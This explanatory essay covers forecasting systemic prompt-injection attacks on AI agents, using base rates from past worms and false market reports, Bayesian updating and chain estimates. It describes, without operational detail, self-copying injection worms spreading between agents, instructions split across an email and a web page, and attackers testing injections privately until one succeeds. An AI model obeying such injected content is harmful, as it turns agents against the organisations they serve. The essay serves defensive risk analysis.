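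Two cases from 2017 show how much damage a modern worm can do. In May, WannaCry encrypted files on more than 200,000 Windows computers and demanded ransoms. It used a US National Security Agency attack tool that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published four weeks earlier. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many people hadn't installed it. Johansmeyer puts the loss at $4 billion, or $5.2 billion in 2025 dollars. In June, NotPetya entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread within their networks. The White House estimated its cost at $10 billion.

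The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. WannaCry collected about $140,000 in ransoms and caused $4 billion of damage. The two worms support the sceptics' view that this kind of attack is a poor way to make money, but also the reply that some attackers have other aims.

A forecaster who treats all 24 events in this class as alike will be misled. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage was an accident. The attacks on Change Healthcare and CDK that year each hit a single company, whose customers then couldn't work normally. Since 2009, only two events on the list, WannaCry and NotPetya, have spread themselves from machine to machine, which is a rate of 0.12 large worms a year.

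All these rates also cover every kind of computer system. Garrity found that 28 (5.7%) of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 were in AI products. If AI products accounted for the same share of large events, the 2005–2025 rate would imply 0.03 such events a year, or about one every 37 years. This estimate is very rough, because those 28 flaws were in the software around AI models, and a prompt injection doesn't need such a flaw. But it does show how much lower the rate becomes when it covers only AI.

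### False reports that moved markets

The closest precedents for cascades among trading agents are false public reports that moved a leading share index by about 1% or more within minutes before prices reversed. Two well-known cases since Twitter opened in 2006 fit this description, which gives a rate of 0.1 a year. The count shouldn't start in 2013, the year of the earlier case, because starting from an event it includes would inflate the rate, here to about 0.15 a year.

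In April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, so the attack was deliberate.

The case of April 2025 was probably an accident. On 7 April, with share prices falling over new US tariffs, a false headline said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs for every country except China. Fortune (2025) reports that the S&P 500 rose more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain. According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, an employee at the television channel CNBC put the headline on screen at 10:18, wrongly believing that colleagues had confirmed it. Reuters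 repeated it two minutes later, citing CNBC.

AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets before White House* (2025) describes the claim as an apparent misinterpretation of remarks by Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser. Nobody seems to have established who wrote the headline. PolitiFact found that markets began to rise at 10:09, two minutes before the first posts on X. Some traders might have seen the headline elsewhere first, the early rise might have been a coincidence, or an attacker might have bought before the posts appeared in order to profit. These news reports give no evidence of an attacker doing this, so the case counts as an accident unless better evidence emerges. That leaves one deliberate case in about 20 years, or 0.05 a year.

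Widening the rule slightly to include cryptocurrencies would at least double the number of deliberate cases. In January 2024 hackers took over the X account of the SEC, the US securities regulator, and falsely announced a decision that Bitcoin investors had been waiting for. Bitcoin's price jumped and then fell back. A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023 moved the S&P 500 by only about 0.3%, so it doesn't qualify.

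The class is too small to give a reliable rate, but it is useful for understanding the mechanism. Michigan Public (2025) reports that dozens of X accounts with verification badges had reshared the tariff claim before an account with more than 850,000 followers posted it. An agent that checked CNBC against Reuters would have found two respected sources in agreement. But Reuters had relied on CNBC's headline, and CNBC had aired unconfirmed information, as the two outlets acknowledge in statements that Poynter reprints.

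The class is misleading because false reports circulate constantly and people remember only those that moved prices. Two cases in 20 years may be a fair estimate of successes per year, but not of the chance that any one false report will move prices. A forecaster who expects AI to multiply the number of false reports needs to know that chance, which can't be calculated because nobody has counted the failures. Both market moves also reversed in under half an hour, so although they would have reached step 5 if their targets had been AI agents, it is harder to argue that they caused the serious loss of step 6.

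### Weighing the classes

These figures disagree partly because they measure different steps of the ladder, so averaging them would be meaningless. The 0.08 is the yearly rate at which somebody first tries a given technique, while the 0.5–6% is the chance that anyone ever exploits a given flaw. The cyber events all involve very large losses, and the market cases involve large but brief price moves.

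What remains is a real disagreement about which past cases AI agents resemble. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a method called similarity-based forecasting, which gives more weight to cases that are more like the one in question. For attacks on agents, three kinds of similarity matter most:

- Mechanism: whether the attack would succeed for the same reasons.
- Incentive: whether similar people would want to carry it out, and what they would gain.
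- Exposure: how many targets an attacker can reach, and how well defended they are.

For a fabricated report aimed at trading agents, the market cases are fairly close on all three. For a split instruction, neither the market cases nor the large cyber events help much, so the forecaster has to rely on demonstration lags and software flaws. Because both are weak guides, the estimate should have a wide range.

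A base rate for self-replicating injections is harder to choose. About ten of the 14 events between 1998 and 2004, including Melissa, ILOVEYOU and MyDoom, were worms that emailed copies of themselves, often to addresses they found on the victim's computer. Their mechanism is very close to that of Miessler's worm, except that a person usually had to open the message. Johansmeyer's list has at most one such event since 2004, Storm Worm in 2007. By then email providers had learned to filter dangerous attachments, and software makers had changed risky default settings.

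Well-maintained AI agent products are probably more like email in 2020, and agents that someone set up once and forgot are probably more like email in 2000. As in 2000, many people are connecting similar, poorly understood software to their messages for the first time. But a few companies run most of the leading models and can change them quickly, and email providers already know how to delete identical messages in bulk.

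A forecaster can turn this judgement into weights by scoring each period from 0 to 1 on each kind of similarity and multiplying the scores. A period that scores low on any one kind then gets little weight. The scores below are invented, and the rates cover only large email worms.

| Period | Worms per year | Mechanism | Incentive | Exposure | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
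| 1999–2004 | 1.67 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.096 | 20% |
| 2005–2025 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.384 | 80% |

The weighted rate is 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 0.37 a year. Nearly all of it comes from the early period, despite that period's 20% weight. If AI products account for 5.7% of such events, the same as their share of newly exploited flaws, injection worms would cause losses on this scale about 0.02 times a year. Doubling the early period's exposure score raises this only to 0.03, while raising the AI share to 20% gives 0.07. Forecasters would therefore gain more from studying how much of attackers' attention will go to agents than from fine-tuning the scores.

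### More agents, more opportunities

A year with many agents offers more opportunities for attack than a year with few, but a rate per year counts them equally. If the number of agents has doubled every year, the four years from 2023 to 2026 offered only about as many opportunities as 1.9 years at the 2026 number of agents (1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1). Four years without a large injection worm would then be only about as reassuring as two years at that number.

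The same growth would affect a forecast even more. If attacks rose in proportion to agents, a rate of 0.02 this year would become 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 over the next three years, for an expected total of 0.28 events, compared with 0.06 at a constant rate.

However, attacks may not rise in proportion to the number of agents, because attackers have limited time and defenders improve. The number of people online grew roughly sixfold between 2004 and 2024, yet large cyber events became rarer. In Garrity's figures, published flaws increased by 45% while exploited ones increased by 10%. If attacks on agents followed the same pattern, doubling the number of agents would raise attacks by only about 20%.

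Worms may not follow either pattern, because a small rise in the reproduction number (the average number of agents that each infected agent infects) from below 1 to above 1 can turn a minor outbreak into a very large one. The total number of agents is therefore a poor measure of the opportunity for worms. A better measure is the number of agents that read messages from strangers and can send messages without approval.

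## How to build and update a probability estimate

A base rate is only a starting point for forecasting an attack. A forecaster must also define exactly what would count as one, turn the available evidence into a probability, and update that probability when new evidence arrives. The example here is a forecast of a costly systemic attack in 2027, and most of its inputs are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

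### Writing the question

The example question is whether a deliberate attack in 2027 will make AI agents at 100 or more unrelated organisations take harmful actions, with total losses of at least $100 million. The answer is yes if, by 30 June 2028, a national cybersecurity agency or two security companies with separate evidence report that this happened.

The word "deliberate" rules out accidents, and requiring 100 organisations rules out a very expensive attack on one company's agent. Requiring the agents to take the harmful actions rules out malware that only hides in a coding agent's settings, which some forecasters would otherwise count. The extra six months allow for slow reporting, since the public learned what OpenAI's agents were doing on a German wiki about four months after the activity began.

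The $100 million threshold is well above the ransoms in CSIS's *Who Pays?*, which range from the $4.4 million that Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021 to the $19 million that a law firm paid in 2026. The question also needs a rule for conflicting loss estimates, because the Melissa virus would meet the threshold under one of its two estimates ($1.3 billion) but not the other ($80 million). One simple rule is to use the median of all published estimates.

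RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a useful model. It lists the 19 countries that count, the kinds of organisation that can attribute an attack to a state, and examples of sufficient disruption, such as an outage of two hours or losses above $1 million. It also excludes attacks that defenders blocked and espionage that caused no disruption. One weakness is that the question closed and resolved on the same day, 1 July 2026, so it would not have counted a June attack that investigators traced to a state in August.

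Vague wording can leave a forecasting question unresolved for years. Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto GPT be first reported* (2023) asked when an agent would first be used to do "significant" harm. The median forecast was May 2024, and forecasters gave a 75% chance that it would happen by mid-January 2025. By mid-2025, nobody had resolved the question.

Compositional attacks need a separate question, probably without a loss threshold, because even one success would be newsworthy. One possible question is whether anyone will document a real case of an agent obeying an instruction that an attacker had split between two separately delivered items, such as an email and a web page.

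### Forecasts and models that already exist

No published forecast seems to match either question, but several are close. RAND's forecasters gave a related event a final probability of 4%, and it did not happen. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Metaculus forecasters gave this a 1% probability, and it did not happen either.

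These results are only weak evidence that the crowds were right. A forecaster who put "yes" at 40% on RAND's question gave "no" a 60% chance, and one who put "yes" at 4% gave "no" a 96% chance, so the "no" favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.6. It takes many resolved questions to tell a good forecaster of rare events from a complacent one.

Forecasts of larger disasters disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey about AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cost at least $100 billion. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly 16% by 2031. Around October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 1,000 people or cost at least $200 billion before 2032. Nearly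 any event that met this higher threshold would also count in the Institute's survey, yet the Metaculus probability is more than twice as high.

Both questions also include accidents and many uses of AI unrelated to attacks on agents, so copying either number into a forecast of systemic attacks would be a mistake.

The survey closest to this subject is Jagielski's *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (2025), an informal poll from that spring in which security researchers named the worst result of prompt injection they expected that year. Most chose malicious code or stolen data, and no group of answers was about injections spreading between agents. Only one published comment gave a figure for the damage, a guess of less than $10 million by the end of the year.

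Risk models are more useful than these forecasts because they show how the number was calculated. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built for SaferAI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For the model of ransomware against small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each factor, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other eight models, the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts.

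None of the nine models covers attacks on AI agents, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Estimates from their human and simulated experts of how much AI would raise the total risk sometimes differed more than tenfold. The method still transfers to agents. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that models of unprecedented risks have to rely heavily on expert judgement at first, and notes that the US nuclear regulator uses expert judgement successfully for power plants.

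Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, modelled worms that destroy data by exploiting software flaws. For each type of attacker, they multiplied capability by willingness to get the chance of an attack, then multiplied that by the likely damage. They also asked experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the risk directly, and the answers depended heavily on how the question was framed. The median expert's probability of a worm costing $10 billion or more implied damage of about $2.4 billion a year. When the question was about total damage from all worms of this kind, whatever their size, the median was about $15 billion. Smaller worms could explain some of this gap, but Halstead and Righetti found the higher figure implausible because a few large worms should cause most of the damage. Any forecaster can use the same check by estimating a risk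 in two ways and comparing the results.

### What zero cases prove

If agents have been common enough for a large systemic attack since about mid-2025, 1.5 years have passed without a known case. We can use that record to estimate the probability of one in the next year.

If such attacks happen at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of none in 1.5 years is e^(−1.5λ). At two attacks a year, that chance is 5%. So 1.5 years without an attack rules out very high rates but barely helps distinguish between rates of 0.3, 0.03 and 0.003 a year.

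To get a single probability, a forecaster has to decide how plausible each rate was before seeing the data. This starting assumption is called a prior. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known, gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Multiply the weight of each rate by e^(−1.5λ), the chance that it would have produced 1.5 quiet years. This makes high rates less plausible.
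2. Average the chance of one more quiet year, e^(−λ), over the new weights. The result is √(1.5/2.5), or about 0.775.
3. Subtract this from 1, which gives about a 23% chance of at least one attack next year.

A flat prior gives every rate the same weight, so it treats 10 to 11 attacks a year as no less plausible than zero to one. The Jeffreys prior gives the lower range about six times as much weight as the higher one. With a flat prior, the square root disappears and the chance of an attack is 1 − 1.5/2.5, or 40%.

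The possibility of missed attacks raises these figures. If people would detect only 30% of attacks, 1.5 years without a detected attack provide as much evidence as 0.45 years of perfect observation. The Jeffreys calculation becomes 1 − √(0.45/1.45), or about 44%.

But this 44% includes attacks that nobody notices, while the example question counts only documented ones. If the detection rate stays at 30%, the chance of a documented attack is still 23%. Forecasters who raise their estimate because of poor detection should therefore check whether their question counts undetected attacks.

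| Starting assumption | Every attack detected | 30% detected |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 23% | 44% |
| Flat prior | 40% | 69% |
| Prior with an average rate of 0.02 a year | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The last row uses the rough base rate for very costly injection worms from the comparison of reference classes. Because that rate is uncertain, the prior is wide (a gamma distribution with shape 0.5). It gives 1.9% before the quiet period and 1.8% afterwards, so the data barely changes the estimate. The example question covers more kinds of attack and has a lower loss threshold, so its base rate should be somewhat higher.

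The estimates in the table range from about 2% to 69%, even though they all use the same observation. The Jeffreys figure of 23% is a poor forecast for this question, because it would be the same for any event that hasn't happened in 1.5 years, however implausible. It is most useful as a warning against treating the lack of cases as proof of safety.

### Multiplying the steps

A chain estimate uses more of what is known. For the example question, it needs four inputs:

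- Serious attempts: how many attackers a year launch an attack that could plausibly cause a large loss.
- Reach: the chance that an attempt gets hostile content in front of enough agents at enough organisations.
- Shared weakness: the chance that a large share of those agents then do what the attacker wants.
- Loss: the chance that the total damage is at least $100 million.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. With illustrative values, the expected number of successful attacks a year is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.036), or about 3.5%.

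The quiet period is more useful for checking the first input, the number of serious attempts per year, than for forecasting the final event. At three attempts a year, we would expect 4.5 in 1.5 years. The chance of seeing none would be only 1% if people detected every attempt, and 26% if they detected 30% of them. An estimate of three a year is reasonable only if most attempts go unnoticed or attackers become much more active in 2027. A forecaster who expects neither should use a lower number.

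The value of 0.2 for shared weakness comes partly from the correlation model, in which a typical injection had about a 6% chance of compromising more than 100 of 1,000 agents. An attacker who tests many injections in private and sends only the best one should do better, so 0.2 is plausible, but nobody has measured this probability on real products.

Each of the four inputs could be far off. The table shows how the 3.5% estimate changes when one input takes a low or high value and the others stay the same.

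| Input | Low | Central | High | Resulting chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.6–11% |
| Reach | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9–8.6% |
| Shared weakness | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9–8.6% |
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6–5.8% |

The chance is 0.006% if all four are low and 71% if all four are high. The number of attempts matters most in this example, so better evidence about attackers would narrow the forecast more than another measurement of attack success rates. Murray and colleagues similarly found that their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step. But no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in their models, so this test is worth repeating for each new forecast.

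The two extremes require every input to be wrong in the same direction, so a simulation gives a better idea of the likely range. The usual method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. If each of the four inputs can take only three values, low (25% chance), central (50%) or high (25%), there are 81 combinations, few enough to calculate exactly.

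The median result is about 2%, but the average is 5.8% because a few combinations of high values pull it up. About 39% of the results are below 1%, and 17% are above 10%. Someone who believes these ranges should forecast the average of 5.8% rather than the 3.5% from the central values. Unlikely high values can affect the forecast more than the best guesses do. In two of SaferAI's nine models, for example, estimated risk fell when attackers had the AI systems of the time, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and less lopsided ranges than the original estimates.

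That calculation assumes the four inputs are independent. But a world with more capable and widely used agents might have more attempts, more reach and larger losses together. If the inputs are always all low, all central or all high, the average rises from 5.8% to about 20%. The true probability is probably between these figures.

Steps can also depend on each other within a single attack. An attacker skilled enough to reach thousands of organisations is probably also good at writing injections. If the probability of a shared weakness is 0.2 for attempts in general but 0.5 for those that reach enough agents, the estimate should use 0.5, which raises the result from 3.5% to 8.6%. To account for this dependence, Murray and colleagues had experts estimate each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. They also took every input in a given simulation run from the same expert, which preserved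 correlations between inputs, such as when an expert was pessimistic about all of them.

Adding steps can make an estimate worse, because each one lowers the product and it is easy to forget that an attacker might skip a step or find another route. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones when data is scarce. They simplified their own model by estimating whether anyone in each class of attackers would be willing to release a worm, but later thought they should have estimated the number of attackers in each class separately.

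### Updating on evidence

A forecaster should update the estimate by comparing how likely the new evidence would be if a large attack is coming in 2027 with how likely it would be if one isn't. The ratio of these two likelihoods determines how far the estimate should move.

Suppose investigators report in early 2027 that an injection copied itself between the agents of several dozen real users but did little damage. The forecaster thinks there was a 40% chance of such a report by then if a large attack is coming and an 8% chance if it isn't, so the report is five times as likely in the first case.

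Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. The odds are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't, so a probability of 3.5% means odds of 0.035/0.965, or 0.036. Multiplying by five gives 0.18, and converting back to a probability gives 0.18/1.18, or about 15%. Because the starting probability was so low, a large attack in 2027 is still unlikely even after strong evidence.

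If no such report appears, the estimate should fall. The chance of no report was 60% if an attack is coming and 92% if it isn't, a ratio of 0.65, which lowers the estimate from 3.5% to 2.3%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a report of a small outbreak has to lower it at least a little when there is no report. The fall is smaller than the rise would have been because no report was likely either way. If people would report only 30% of such outbreaks, the estimate falls only to 3.2%.

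The next table applies the same rule to other observations. The ratios are rough judgements, and another forecaster might reasonably choose different ones. It is best to write them down before seeing the evidence, since almost anything can seem like a warning sign afterwards.

| Observation | Ratio | 3.5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying injection spreads among real users' agents | 5 | 15% |
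| Attackers use one injection successfully against several companies' products | 3 | 10% |
| Far more people let agents answer strangers' messages without approval | 2 | 7% |
| Researchers build another worm in a laboratory | 1.1 | 3.8% |
| No small outbreak appears when one was expected | 0.65 | 2.3% |
| Leading agents withstand attackers who adapt to their defences, in independent tests | 0.5 | 1.8% |

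Another laboratory worm should barely change the estimate, because researchers would build one whether or not criminals were about to use one. News coverage of an experiment the forecaster has already counted has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the estimate at all. Ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent findings, each with a ratio of 5, would raise an estimate of 3.5% to 48%, but if the second finding repeats the first, the estimate should rise only to 15%.

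A split instruction that got past a commercial product's filter would hardly change this forecast, since it bears mainly on compositional attacks.

Miessler's scenario of a prompt injection worm has two conditions that anyone can check: openly available models catch up with GPT-6 or Fable 5, and most people connect agents to their messages. Neither would be strong evidence of a coming attack, since both could easily happen without one. But once both have happened, the attackers in the scenario have no reason to keep waiting, so each month without a visible attack becomes stronger evidence against the scenario. This applies mainly to a worm that publishes everyone's data at once. Miessler also describes a version in which attackers use stolen passwords sparingly and nobody notices for months, and the lack of a visible attack is much weaker evidence against that version.

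The estimate should also fall as the deadline approaches if nothing has happened. At a constant rate, the 3.5% for the whole of 2027 becomes about 1.8% by 1 July because only half the year is left. This drop isn't evidence that attacks are becoming rarer. A fair comparison with January's forecast would use the chance for the next 12 months.

When news overturns an assumption, a forecaster should recheck every input in the chain that depended on it instead of adjusting only the final estimate. For example, in Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert expected AI to help many moderately skilled hackers develop the most powerful software exploits by 2031, and the median experienced forecaster expected this by 2029. Both forecasts came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates are too late.

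### Whether adaptive attackers make the numbers misleading

Attackers can study the defences, test their options and even read the forecast, whereas the methods above treat an attack somewhat like an earthquake. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that attackers' ability to adapt makes ordinary probability estimates unreliable and sometimes harmful.

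Publishing an estimate can make it wrong. If defenders rank five possible attacks and protect against the most likely one, a terrorist who knows the ranking may choose the third. Another terrorist might trust the defenders' judgement and choose the attack they rank as most likely to succeed, which would make even a random ranking turn out to be right.

Attackers can also learn things that defenders don't know. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist chooses between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. Defenders can concentrate on one plan and cut its deaths to 100,000, or split their budget and cut either plan's deaths to 200,000. Under a standard analysis, the terrorist would choose plan B, so defenders should concentrate on B.

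But suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the terrorist switches to A. Concentrating the budget on B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting it saves 576,000. The standard analysis therefore leads to the worse defence, even though both of its success probabilities were correct.

Attackers of AI agents can do this kind of research easily, because they can test injections on their own copy of a product. If they gave up whenever a test failed, there would be fewer attempts but a higher success rate, and the chance of a large attack would stay at 3.5%. If they keep searching until they find something that works, the number of attempts stays at 3 while shared weakness might rise from 0.2 to 0.8, which would raise the chance of a large attack to about 13%.

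Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which defended multiplying the chance of an attack, its chance of success and its consequences. The paper called the product, expected consequences, "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". It also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural hazards in this respect. On this view, not knowing an attacker's plans is one more source of uncertainty, which the analyst expresses as a probability.

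The argument continued in the same journal. Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations that the 2010 paper had already identified. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that Ezell had refuted none of their technical points. They also argued that having intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know may be worse than useless when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

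Brown and Cox are right that a forecast has to include attackers' choices, but their examples don't show that probabilities are useless. The better answer they give in the two-plan example also uses probabilities, and they accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. The calculation with 0.8 above does this crudely. The effect of publishing a forecast also depends on its content. An attacker learns little from a 3.5% chance that some large attack will happen somewhere in 2027, but could learn a lot from a ranking of the products most likely to fail.

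Numbers also help people see where they disagree. Halstead and Righetti's respondents broadly agreed about the size of the overall risk but disagreed substantially about how willing governments would be to release a worm. But readers may remember the 3.5% figure and forget that it came from four guesses.

### When to use a range or a stress test

How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a systemic attack would cost a company $10 million, and the company could prevent the loss by having staff approve every message its agents send. If approval costs $20,000 a year, it is worthwhile if the annual chance of an attack is above 0.2%. If it costs $2 million a year, the chance has to be above 20%. A forecaster whose range is 1–10% can settle both cases without narrowing it. If approval costs $200,000 a year, the threshold is 2%, which is inside the range, so further work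 on the estimate could change the decision.

When the range can't be narrowed, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the plausible probabilities. At a 10% chance of attack, the company's expected loss without approval is $1 million, so it should pay the $200,000. This rule is cautious and depends almost entirely on the top of the range. It requires less guesswork than a single estimate, but someone still has to decide whether 10% is plausible and 30% isn't.

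A stress test avoids the question of likelihood by assuming that the attack has happened. A company could pretend that an injection has compromised every agent that reads email, then measure how long it takes to find those agents, cut off their access and replace their passwords, and check whether staff can keep working without them. If the cleanup takes two days, the company has found a serious problem whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 10%. The same preparation helps after a faulty model update or another accident. Brown and Cox favour this kind of resilience for infrastructure because it doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker will do.

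Stress tests are particularly useful for compositional attacks, since hardly any of the inputs for a chain estimate have been measured on real products. They are less useful for deciding how much to spend, because almost any precaution looks worthwhile if the attack is assumed to be certain. An insurer setting a price, or a company choosing between protection against worms and against stolen passwords, still needs at least a rough probability.
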